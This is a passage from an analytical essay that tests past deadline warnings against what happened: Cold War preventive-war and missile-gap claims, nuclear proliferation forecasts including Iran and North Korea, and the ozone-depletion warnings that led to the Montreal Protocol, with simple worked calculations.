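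The Soviet Union got its bomb and dissolved in 1991 without the war that Russell predicted. The window that advocates of preventive war warned about therefore did not close. Luck may have helped, and the prediction gave no date, only "sooner or later." But people ignored the warning for more than forty years and the harm didn't come, which counts heavily against it. The proposed remedy would also have been certain to kill millions of people to prevent a war that was only possible.

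### The missile gap

The next deadline concerned intercontinental missiles, which could carry a nuclear warhead from the Soviet Union to the United States in about half an hour. A 1957 American intelligence estimate gave 500 as the most the Soviets might have by mid-1961. This expected Soviet lead became known as the "missile gap", and it implied that the United States had less than four years to catch up. By mid-1961 the Soviets had only four of these missiles. The danger had not appeared by the stated date, so this window did not close either.

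### The window of vulnerability

In the late 1970s the argument returned in a more technical form. "Window" now meant a period of danger. It would begin in the early 1980s, when Soviet missiles would supposedly be able to destroy American ones in their silos (underground launchers), and end in the middle or late 1980s, when the United States would have new missiles. The closing-window claim was that the United States had to build those missiles quickly, or the Soviets would be able to attack or blackmail it in the meantime.

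In 1974 the Soviets started to deploy missiles with several warheads, each of which could hit a different target. About 200 of these missiles, with ten warheads each, could deliver two warheads to each of the 1,000 American Minuteman silos, leaving most of the Soviet force in reserve. After such an attack, the United States would still have its submarines and bombers, but supporters of new missiles argued that it could no longer destroy the remaining Soviet silos. They said a president could then only attack Soviet cities, knowing that the Soviets would destroy American cities in return, and might give in instead.

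All of this depended on accuracy. Analysts measure it by the "circular error probable", or CEP, the distance from the target within which half of the warheads land. They also need to know how close a warhead must explode to destroy a silo. Call this distance R. It shrinks as builders harden the silo to withstand more pressure. If misses scatter evenly around the target, the chance that one warhead destroys the silo is

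1 − 0.5^((R / CEP)²).

Suppose that R is 300 meters and every warhead works. With a CEP of 220 meters, one warhead destroys the silo 72 percent of the time, and two destroy it 92 percent of the time. With a CEP of 400 meters, the figures are 32 and 54 percent. If two warheads were aimed at each of 1,000 American silos, about 76 missiles would survive at the smaller CEP and about 460 at the larger. Adding 180 meters to the CEP would therefore leave almost half of the missiles for retaliation, instead of very few.

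In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft rejected the idea of a disarming Soviet strike without settling how accurate Soviet missiles were. It assessed American missiles, bombers and submarines together, according to excerpts from its report republished by the National Institute for Public Policy. Soviet missiles fired from submarines near the American coast would arrive before those fired from Soviet territory. If the Soviets launched them all at once, the bomber bases would be hit first, and the United States could fire its missiles before the silos were hit. If they delayed the submarine launches so that all the missiles arrived together, most of the bombers on alert would have time to escape. Neither plan would hit the American submarines at sea.

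The commission was still concerned that the silos were vulnerable, and it thought the United States needed new missiles that could destroy hardened Soviet targets. But it recommended putting the new missile, the MX, in existing Minuteman silos, whose vulnerability had been the main argument for building the MX.

Soviet records show that the danger to American missile silos was much smaller than American analysts thought. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Communist Party adviser on the defense industry, including missile test results. American intelligence had estimated that half the warheads from the improved missiles of the late 1970s would land within 220 to 280 meters of their targets. Soviet planners, working from their own tests, put the distance at 350 to 400 meters. The Soviets did build missiles accurate to 220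 meters, but they decided to develop them only in 1983 and first deployed them in 1988. Podvig calculated that in 1991 the Soviet force's ability to destroy silos barely reached the level American analysts had attributed to it ten years earlier.

American analysts also overestimated the strength of Soviet missile silos. They thought the silos could withstand at least 5,000 pounds per square inch, and some estimates reached 25,000. The strongest could withstand 1,500, and about 40 percent could withstand no more than 150. Those who argued that the United States was weak compared what each side would have left after being attacked, so overestimating the silos made the surviving Soviet force look larger than it would have been.

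The evidence about Soviet intentions is less direct, but it supports the same conclusion. The Soviets spent heavily on missiles that could still be launched after a nuclear attack, on mobile launchers and on early-warning radar, all of which help a country retaliate. They also dropped a project for guided warheads, which would have been much more accurate. A country planning a first strike is unlikely to have given that project up. Podvig attributes much of the Soviet program to the momentum of a military industry that nobody controlled, and does not conclude that the program was harmless.

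A defender of the original warning could say that the danger depended on how strong the Soviets believed they were, since a government that thinks it can win may take risks. The Scowcroft Commission described deterrence as a set of beliefs in the minds of Soviet leaders. But the exaggerated figures were American, and Soviet planners had the test results from which to judge their own strength.

The danger predicted for the early 1980s, known as the window of vulnerability, therefore did not materialize. The new American missiles weren't ready, but the Soviets could not have destroyed most of the old ones, and no attack came. Fear of the coming Soviet advantage still helped supporters of new weapons win approval for the MX and for Trident II, a missile launched from submarines, and later for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to shoot down missiles in flight.

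## Forecasts that many more states would soon have nuclear weapons

Once the Soviet Union had the bomb, people asked which country would be next. The chance to limit nuclear weapons shrinks as the technology spreads, because each year more countries have the reactors and engineers to build a bomb, and an agreement that four nuclear states might accept is much harder to reach among twenty. From the late 1950s, officials and scientists warned that governments had only a few years to stop the spread, and many of them gave numbers and dates.

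### The forecasts and the count

*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a study for the Brookings Institution, compared about sixty years of such forecasts with what happened. In 1957, for example, American intelligence analysts thought Canada, France and Sweden could each build a bomb within ten years without outside help. In February 1963 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy that at least eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade.

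A month later Kennedy told reporters that "unless we are successful" there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He also spoke of 15 to 25 in the 1970s, which is the figure people usually quote. The British novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist, had gone further in December 1960, telling a meeting of American scientists it was certain that, unless governments restricted nuclear weapons, China and several other states would have stocks of bombs within six years and some of those bombs would go off within ten.

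| Forecast | Nuclear states at the time | What it said | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, 1957 | 3 | Canada, France and Sweden able to build a bomb by 1967 | France tested one in 1960; the other two never built one |
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 4 | 12 countries able to build bombs within five years | Two of the 12, France and China, had done so by 1965 |
| Snow, 1960 | 4 | China and several others with stocks of bombs by 1966 | China tested its first bomb in 1964 |
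| McNamara, 1963 | 4 | At least eight more by 1973 | Two more, China and Israel |
| Kennedy, 1963 | 4 | 10 by 1970, 15 or 20 by 1975 | 6 in 1970, 7 in 1975 |
| Leonard Beaton, 1966 | 5 | Up to 32 by 1995 | 8 in 1995 |
| CIA, 1975 | 7 | Ten more with the potential and a motive | Two of the ten, South Africa and Pakistan, built weapons |

These counts include Israel and Pakistan from the time they are thought to have had usable weapons, and India from its 1974 test. They leave out three former Soviet republics that inherited weapons and gave them up. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

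Snow's prediction about explosions was also wrong. In 1963 governments banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, but the superpowers kept building weapons and China joined them, so most of what Snow feared would lead to an explosion did happen. Yet nobody used a nuclear weapon in the following ten years, and nobody has since.

### Why the forecasters expected too many

Yusuf worked from declassified American intelligence estimates and from English-language books and articles by outside experts. Most were American, and none were Soviet or Chinese. He found that the forecasters were persistently too pessimistic, the outside experts more so than the intelligence agencies. None of them doubted that nuclear weapons would keep spreading, though the optimists thought governments could slow the spread.

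Every country that built nuclear weapons had appeared beforehand on at least one forecaster's list of likely candidates. The lists were very long, however, so this is weaker evidence of foresight than it may seem. If every country that forecasters had at some point ranked among the leading candidates had built nuclear weapons, the world would have had at least 19 nuclear powers by 2009.

The forecasters were worse at predicting dates, and their estimates were sometimes too early and sometimes too late. China held its first nuclear test in 1964. In 1957 American analysts had expected it after 1967. In 1960 they correctly changed their estimate to between 1962 and 1964, but in 1962 they decided that technical trouble and the loss of Soviet help might delay the test by several years. The analysts had also all expected China to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. They expected India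 to test in 1967 or 1968, and it did so in 1974.

Yusuf thinks the forecasters' main mistake was to consider whether countries could build nuclear weapons but ignore whether they wanted to. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defense minister, wrote that "no country has resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it was able to. But two other British writers, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, judged that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957, and it had not built one. In 1962 they listed ten capable or nearly capable countries, and judged that the mood favored nuclear weapons in only two, China and West Germany.

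Beaton abandoned this view after China's test, when he forecast up to 32 nuclear states. His forecast was perhaps the most pessimistic of the Cold War, and Yusuf considers it little more than conjecture. American intelligence also raised its estimate after a test. In 1966 it thought only India was likely to build a bomb in the next several years, but in 1975, a year after India's test, the CIA named ten countries. Forecasters became much more worried about other countries after one new state tested a bomb, although the test was little evidence of what Spain or Argentina wanted.

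Some of these forecasts deserve a milder judgment than the table suggests. Sweden's decision not to build a bomb doesn't disprove a statement that it *could* build one by 1967. The 1957 analysts said that Canada was the least inclined of their three candidates, and McNamara's memorandum rated each country's motives as well as its abilities. Four of the eight countries on McNamara's list eventually built weapons. People remember Kennedy's public version, which left out the motives.

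Yusuf also forecast that, if experts had always expected too much proliferation, the nuclear world of 2020 would probably look like that of 2009, with at most a modest spread. There were nine nuclear states in both years.

### Whether governments prevented the spread

Kennedy's warning was conditional, and governments did act. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognized nuclear powers promise to work toward disarmament. Almost every country has joined.

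*Toward a More Proliferated World?* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020) argues that the treaty, American promises to defend allies and the threat of sanctions together averted the harm. Some good evidence supports this view. In 1960 American analysts predicted that European countries able to build a bomb would choose not to as long as they could rely on American protection. The protection continued, and West Germany and Italy never built one. The United States has also threatened to reduce its protection when an ally considered a bomb, as it did with South Korea in the 1970s.

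The rival explanation is that most countries never wanted nuclear weapons. Even by the most pessimistic count in *The Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas 2011), only 39 of 192 states ever engaged in nuclear activities with a possible military use. Of those, 28 gave up and ten acquired weapons. Pelopidas argues that the word "proliferation", which strategists borrowed from biology around 1960, makes the spread of bombs sound automatic, like cell division. The word also obscures declines in the number of nuclear states, which by Pelopidas's count fell from 11 in 1991, including the former Soviet republics, to seven in 1996.

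Egypt is the best counterexample to the idea that nuclear weapons spread in a chain reaction, with each country's program prompting its rivals to start their own. Egypt began a nuclear weapons program in the 1950s, when its army was stronger than Israel's and few people knew of Israel's nuclear work. By the early 1970s Egypt had lost a war to Israel, the Israeli program was better known, and the Soviet Union had given Egypt no dependable nuclear guarantee. Egypt still gave up its nuclear ambitions, although a chain reaction would have led it to speed up its program.

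Pelopidas also points out that Britain and France built bombs despite American protection, while South Africa gave up its bombs and Libya stopped trying to build one without such protection. These cases show that a guarantee is neither necessary nor sufficient to keep a country from having nuclear weapons, but it could still have made the difference for West Germany or South Korea. The political scientist Etel Solingen emphasizes domestic politics instead. In her account, leaders who depend on trade and foreign investment to stay in power have good reason to avoid the bomb, while leaders who have turned away from the world economy have much less to lose by pursuing it.

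A third possibility is that some governments wanted the bomb but couldn't manage to build it. The political scientist Jacques Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 17 serious weapons projects, meaning those with a clear commitment from the country's leaders:

| Projects begun | Number | Succeeded | Average time to a first weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
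| From 1970 to 2013 | 10 | 3 | About 17 years |

Hymans blames the slowdown on bad management. In many of the later countries, rulers bullied their scientists and promoted flatterers, while the early projects mostly let the experts run things. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had spent about a billion dollars without making any highly enriched uranium of its own. China succeeded because an unusually able general, Nie Rongzhen, protected the scientists from Mao's politics. He finished two years before the Cultural Revolution, which would probably have wrecked the work. Technical difficulty doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, since later projects did no better even though much of the science was no longer secret. Hymans doesn't give the treaty most of the credit for the slowdown. Its inspections were weak until the early 1990s, and inspectors didn't know about Iraq's large weapons project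 until after the Gulf War.

Hymans's figures also provide a test of Kennedy's number. If a project took seven years on average, a country had to start by about 1968, the year governments began to sign the treaty, to have a bomb in 1975. Only seven countries had started serious projects by 1970. Even without the treaty, there could not easily have been 15 nuclear states in 1975, so the window for action did not close on the date Kennedy gave.

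It is much harder to say whether the treaty mattered later. Governments began a serious project about once every four years both before and after 1970, but far more countries were able to start one in the later period, so a smaller share of them tried. The treaty, American protection and lack of interest could each explain that decline, and they overlapped. For most countries, the claim that the treaty averted a later spread therefore cannot be scored. The alarming forecasts may also have helped prevent the spread they predicted, since they informed American policies that strengthened the system of controls.

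### Iran's renewed deadlines

Iran is the clearest example of a renewed deadline. In April 1984 Jane's Defence Weekly, a British magazine, reported that Iran would probably have a bomb within two years. Zenko writes in *Iran's Nuclear Program* that the estimate rested on how long German firms would need to finish a power reactor at Bushehr. The US State Department replied that the reactors there were not well suited to weapons. The one in question first ran in 2011. But the magazine was right to be suspicious, because Iran's leaders decided that same month to restart the nuclear program, and they secretly pursued uranium enrichment.

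| Year of forecast | Who made it | When Iran would have a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Jane's Defence Weekly | By 1986 |
| 1992 | Shimon Peres, Israeli foreign minister | By 1999 |
| 1993 | Benjamin Netanyahu, Israeli opposition politician | By 1999 |
| 1995 | Netanyahu | 1998 to 2000 |
| 1995 | Senior American and Israeli officials | About 2000 |
| 1997 | Experts cited in the American press | 2005 to 2007 |
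| 2013 | Israeli intelligence | 2015 or 2016 at the earliest |

The forecasts of 1995 and 1997 come from The Christian Science Monitor's *Imminent Iran nuclear threat?*, a timeline of such warnings. It also includes a 1992 claim by a group of House Republicans that Iran almost certainly already had nearly all the parts for two or three bombs.

Netanyahu's warnings about an Iranian bomb had begun by 1993. Ynetnews' *Netanyahu in 1993* describes an article from that year in which he predicted that Iran would have a bomb by 1999. Writers often date his first warnings to 1992, as the Lowy Institute does. IBTimes UK gives January 1992 for a speech to the Israeli parliament in which he said that Iran was three to five years from being able to build a bomb, and a copy of The Christian Science Monitor's timeline on the blog Informed Comment (2012) has the same date. The Monitor later corrected its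 timeline and moved this warning to 1995. The corrected date is probably right, and the 1992 date may have survived because people copied the older version. The forecast was wrong on either date, because Iran had no bomb in 1997 or in 2000.

Most entries in the table are threat-arrival forecasts, but Netanyahu's 1995 warning was also a closing-window claim, because he said that an international front led by the United States had to "uproot" the threat. The chance to act lasted well past his date. In 2015, at least fifteen years after Iran was supposed to have the bomb, it accepted an agreement that limited its uranium to 3.67 percent enrichment.

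Some of the delay may have come from pressure that the warnings helped to create. According to the Monitor, American pressure on Iran's suppliers had by 1997 pushed the expected date back to between 2005 and 2007. That can explain why the forecasts for 2000 failed, but not why the later ones did, since they already allowed for the pressure. Hymans would add that Iran's program had made very slow progress since it began in the mid-1980s.

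### Breakout time

In the 2010s the argument moved from years to "breakout time", which is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it decided to start today. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235, and weapons designers usually want about 90 percent. Centrifuges do the enriching. Engineers measure their effort in separative work units, and the work needed for one kilogram of product is

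V(product) + W × V(waste) − F × V(feed), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

Here F and W are the kilograms of uranium that go in and come out as waste for each kilogram of product, and x is the share of uranium-235 in each. Suppose that a plant can do 5,000 units of work a year and that a bomb takes 25 kilograms of 90 percent uranium. If the waste contains 0.3, 0.7 and 20 percent uranium-235 in the three cases, the results are:

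| Starting material | Work for each kilogram | Time for one bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 193 units | 50 weeks |
| Uranium at 3.67 percent | 52 units | 14 weeks |
| Uranium at 60 percent | 2.2 units | 4 days |

Almost all the work of enriching uranium comes in the early stages, because most of the unwanted material has to be removed then. A country with enough uranium enriched to 60 percent has therefore done about 99 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent.

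A country with a breakout time of four days could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in four days. It would still have to turn the uranium into metal and build a working device, which could take months or more than a year, and it may never decide to start. Breakout time is a measure of how much warning other governments would have, and it can stay at a few days for years. Forecasters who treat it as the time until a country has a bomb can easily set another deadline that passes without one.

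### The strikes on Iran and the missing uranium

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Under the assumptions above, that is enough for about ten bombs. On June 12 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, about another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel started bombing that day. In a 12-day campaign, Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

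A second war began on February 28, 2026, and nuclear sites came under attack again. In June the United States and Iran signed a preliminary deal, and IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that Iran's promise not to build a bomb would need "very strong" checks, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). Grossi expected his inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, but AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported that the Iranian government said they could come only after a final deal.

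Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites by November 13, when the IAEA sent its members a confidential report, though they had visited the Bushehr power plant in September. The agency did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, and it could not account for the 440 kilograms of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. Grossi had said in March that much of it was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

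The strikes probably made it harder for Iran to build a bomb quickly, but outsiders can no longer calculate its breakout time because they don't know the size of its uranium stock or how many centrifuges still work. Even a plant that could do only 500 units of enrichment work a year, a tenth of the capacity in the example, would need only about six weeks to further enrich enough 60 percent uranium for one bomb. Inspectors therefore worry a great deal about a single plant they can't find.

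Iran has long denied that it wants a bomb. Any claim that the strikes prevented one cannot be scored yet, because no inspection has shown what survived and there is no good evidence that Iran's leaders had decided to build one.

### North Korea

North Korea shows that this kind of window can close. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and new reactors, and inspectors monitored the used fuel that contained its plutonium. The agreement collapsed at the end of 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and began to extract the plutonium. It tested its first bomb in October 2006 and has tested several more since.

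The best chance to prevent North Korea's first nuclear test had probably gone by 2003. While the spent fuel was still in a known pond, a new freeze could have kept its plutonium out of a bomb. Once North Korea had extracted the plutonium and could hide it, other governments would have needed its cooperation to find it. A 2002 warning that they had to secure the fuel before the plutonium was extracted would therefore be rated "held", while a warning that gave them until the first test would have set the deadline about three years too late.

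South Africa built nuclear bombs and then gave them up, so even a finished arsenal isn't strictly irreversible. But its government chose to disarm, and North Korea has kept its weapons despite twenty years of sanctions and summits.

### Warnings of a new wave

Forecasters expected other countries to follow North Korea in building nuclear weapons. In 2004, a United Nations panel warned that damage to the treaty system could soon become "irreversible" and lead to a "cascade" of new nuclear states. South Korea and Japan have not built nuclear weapons, and no other country has joined the nuclear states since North Korea's first test in 2006. The panel's claim looks weaker each year, but it cannot be scored because the panel gave no date and no measure of the damage.

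In 2020, Brewer and colleagues revived the worry with more careful reasons. They argued that allies were losing confidence in American protection, that sanctions were becoming less effective, and that rivalry with Russia and China would make it harder to act together against a new nuclear program. They examined South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey as candidates. Unlike the forecasters of the 1960s, they asked why a government might want the bomb and declined to predict how many would get it. This makes their analysis better, but because they gave no number, the count of nuclear states in 2030 or 2040, the period they had in mind, cannot prove them wrong.

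The wars of 2025 and 2026 are a new reason for this worry. The United States and Israel twice attacked Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, while nobody has attacked North Korea since it acquired them. Other governments may conclude that only a finished bomb protects them, or that trying to build one is the surest way to be attacked. In its November 2026 report, the IAEA called the missing Iranian uranium "a matter of serious proliferation concern" and asked for access "with the utmost urgency", but it did not say when inspections would be too late.

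## Ozone depletion and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the best-documented example of a pollutant that goes on doing damage for decades after people stop releasing it. From the 1930s manufacturers put these gases in refrigerators, and later in spray cans and insulating foam, because they don't burn and hardly react with anything. In 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned in the journal *Nature* that this stability would let CFCs rise high into the atmosphere and destroy the ozone there, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation.

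Almost nothing near the ground breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, the layer that holds most of the ozone. Ultraviolet radiation there splits them and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to a stray oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Destroying ozone doesn't use up the chlorine, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a harmless compound. In winter over Antarctica, a ring of winds called the polar vortex traps air so cold that thin clouds form in it. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the harmless compounds back into reactive chlorine, which destroys much of the ozone within weeks once the sun returns in spring.

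### What a year of delay costs

Let C be the amount of a CFC in the air, E the amount people release each year, and τ the gas's average lifetime. Then

dC/dt = E − C/τ.

The amount of a CFC in the air grows by whatever people release and shrinks by a fraction 1/τ each year, where τ is the gas's lifetime. That lifetime is about 52 years for CFC-11 and 100 years for CFC-12, the two most common CFCs. If all emissions stopped today, about 38 percent of the CFC-11 and 61 percent of the CFC-12 would still be in the air 50 years from now.

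In the mid-1980s, yearly emissions of CFC-12 equaled roughly 5 percent of the amount already in the air, while natural processes removed 1 percent a year. Emissions would have had to fall by 80 percent just to stop the amount from rising. If they had fallen by half, the amount would have kept rising toward two and a half times its starting level.

If CFC-12 emissions stopped completely but ten years late, the air would by then hold 38 percent more CFC-12. The concentration would take 32 years to fall back to its level before the delay, so the ten-year delay would put off recovery by 42 years. A one-year delay would put it off by about five. These are serious setbacks, but no year stands out as the last in which stopping is worthwhile.

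### Warnings without a final date

Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere and could reach 10 to 30 times their 1974 concentrations. They pointed out that any ozone loss from CFCs would probably keep getting worse for some time after anyone observed it, and that recovery could take about as long as the gases last. This was a reason to act before the damage was visible, but their paper gave no date after which action would be useless.

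The US National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, then published four estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if emissions stayed constant:

| Year of report | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7%, with a range of 2% to 20% |
| 1979 | About 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5% to 9% |
| 1984 | 2% to 4% |

The estimates changed so much because chemists kept finding new reactions and remeasuring the speed of known ones. The 1976 report concluded that some regulation would almost certainly be necessary, but that governments could reasonably wait up to two years for better measurements. A two-year delay was acceptable by the equation. But a government that kept waiting for the science to settle would have seen the estimated danger shrink by about four-fifths between 1979 and 1984, and might well have concluded that it didn't need to act.

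The American government acted sooner, banning CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. World production of the two main CFCs fell by about a quarter between 1974 and 1982, then returned almost to its old level by 1987 as other uses grew. Waiting also did little to bring better substitutes. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, scaled back its search for them around 1980, when further regulation began to look unlikely, and revived it in 1986, when regulation looked likely again.

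In May 1985, a year after the academy's reassuring estimate, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", because none included the reactions on cloud particles.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about what caused the ozone hole. Research aircraft were flying through the hole that month, and their measurements largely settled the argument by showing that ozone was disappearing where reactive chlorine was abundant. The treaty required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s and gave poorer countries ten more years. By the equation, these cuts were much too small. But members could tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covered without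 negotiating a new agreement each time. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. In 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries from 2000 to 1996, while poorer countries had until 2010. Every UN member state has since joined, and together they have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

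Governments acted on the scientific case that damage to the ozone layer would build up slowly and take generations to undo. That case did not depend on a last possible date for action. Campaigners and journalists wrote a great deal about spray cans in these years, and one of them may have named such a date.

### The world without regulation

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) estimated what the treaty prevented by simulating a world in which ozone-depleting substances were never regulated and their production grew by 3 percent a year. Their model calculated chemistry, radiation and winds together, so ozone loss could cool the stratosphere and change its circulation, which in turn affected the ozone.

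| Year in the simulation | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2020 | The world has lost 17% of the ozone it had in 1980 |
| About 2040 | The global average falls to the level that now marks the edge of the Antarctic hole, about 30% below 1980 |
| 2053 to 2058 | Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapses almost to zero |
| 2060 | Sunburning ultraviolet in northern midlatitude summers has more than doubled |
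| 2065 | The world has lost 67% of its ozone |

The tropical collapse is the only sudden event in the table. It happens when the air above the tropics rises faster and cools enough for the kind of reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole.

Later simulations included effects on the climate. CFCs are strong greenhouse gases, and ultraviolet radiation stunts plants, which then take up less carbon dioxide. In 2021 the atmospheric scientist Paul Young and colleagues combined these effects, again assuming that CFCs grew by 3 percent a year. They estimated that by the end of this century plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tons less carbon, enough to warm the planet by another 0.5 to 1°C. The greenhouse effect of the CFCs would have added about 1.7°C. The estimate for plants is much less certain than the chemistry, because nobody knows how whole forests would respond to so much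 ultraviolet radiation.

### How much depends on 3 percent growth

If CFC production grew by 3 percent a year, it would be about ten times its 1987 level in 2065. Past production supports both higher and lower growth rates. Production of the two main CFCs grew by more than 10 percent a year before 1974 and by about 6 percent a year from 1982 to 1987. But it was no higher in 1987 than in 1974, even though there was no treaty yet.

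The 3 percent growth rate seems defensible, because people could give up spray cans only once. Demand for refrigeration, foam and solvents was still rising, and China and India had barely begun to buy refrigerators. But even without the treaty, Farman's group would have found the ozone hole, and some countries would have restricted CFCs on their own, as they had in the 1970s. Newman and colleagues' simulation therefore measures the value of all regulation, and only part of that value is due to the treaty.

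The accumulation equation gives a rough idea of how much the assumption matters. A simple hypothetical case is a single gas with a lifetime of 100 years and 1987 emissions equal to 5 percent of the amount already in the air.

| Yearly growth of emissions after 1987 | Amount in the air in 2065 (1987 = 1) | Year the amount reaches 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2 | Never |
| 1% | 4.8 | 2119 |
| 2% | 7.6 | 2073 |
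| 3% | 12.9 | 2053 |

With 3 percent growth in emissions, the amount reaches nine times its 1987 level in 2053, when the tropical collapse begins in the full simulation. If that level triggers the collapse, 1 percent growth delays it into the next century, and constant emissions never cause it because the amount levels off at five times its 1987 level. The most frightening results therefore depend heavily on the assumed growth rate.

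The basic danger does not depend on production growing. With no growth at all, the gas reaches 3.2 times its 1987 level in 2065. With 3 percent growth, it reaches that level in 2020, when the full simulation shows a 17 percent loss of the world's ozone. So even if production had stayed at its 1987 level, the world would probably have lost about a sixth of its ozone by 2065, and the loss would still have been growing. A loss of that size lets in about a quarter more sunburning ultraviolet. This rough calculation ignores the mixture of gases and the changing temperature of the stratosphere, but only very large errors would eliminate the danger.

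### Signs of recovery

The amount of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000. It has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if policies stayed the same, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the next assessment has appeared, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

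These dates are also forecasts, and they have moved later. The 2022 assessment put recovery 17 years later than the 2006 assessment did, according to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*. The date changed partly because estimates of how long the gases last improved, and partly because people released more of them than expected.

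The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about recovery. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992. WMO (2026) reported that the ozone deficit over the Antarctic peaked at 36.7 million tons that year, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and still expected the ozone layer to recover later this century. The 2026 hole peaked at 10.5 million square miles, and Paul Newman, who led the 2009 simulation, estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000.

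Changes in the weather can hide ozone recovery or be mistaken for it. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (2025), Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues used models to work out the pattern that falling chlorine should produce by month and height, which differs from the patterns produced by natural variation and greenhouse gases. They then looked for the chlorine pattern in satellite measurements that began in 2005. By 2018 it was clear enough to attribute the recovery mainly to the decline in ozone-depleting substances, with 95 percent confidence. This is much stronger evidence that the treaty worked than the fact that ozone has stopped falling, because an ineffective treaty would not have produced that pattern.

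### The CFC-11 that should not have existed

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11. Scientists could check this by rearranging the equation to solve for emissions, E = dC/dt + C/τ. In the early 2010s the air held about 230 parts per trillion of the gas, so without emissions the concentration should have fallen by about 4.4 parts per trillion a year. It was falling by about 2, and leaks from old foam and refrigerators could explain the difference. After 2012, the yearly fall slowed to about 1.

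In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the decline of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had slowed. Changes in the winds explained some of the slowdown, but they calculated that emissions must also have risen by about a quarter, and leaks from old products do not increase that suddenly. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, soon found Chinese foam factories whose managers admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the global increase, possibly more, to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 world emissions had fallen back to about where they were before the increase. The illegal production did a little harm but probably ended too soon to delay the ozone layer's recovery by much.

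The monitoring worked partly because the two stations happened to be downwind of the factories. According to the Ozone Secretariat, large areas of the world have no such stations, and the treaty's members could not agree at their November 2026 meeting on how to set up more.

The treaty exempts a larger source of emissions, the ozone-depleting substances that chemical companies use as feedstocks, or raw materials for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that negotiators assumed only 0.5 percent of the feedstock would escape and that production would decline. According to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*, the team now projects that 3.6 percent will escape over the rest of the century, which would delay ozone recovery in the midlatitudes by 6 to 11 years. The treaty's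 members postponed decisions on feedstocks at their 2025 meeting (Earth Negotiations Bulletin 2025).

### Whether there was ever a deadline

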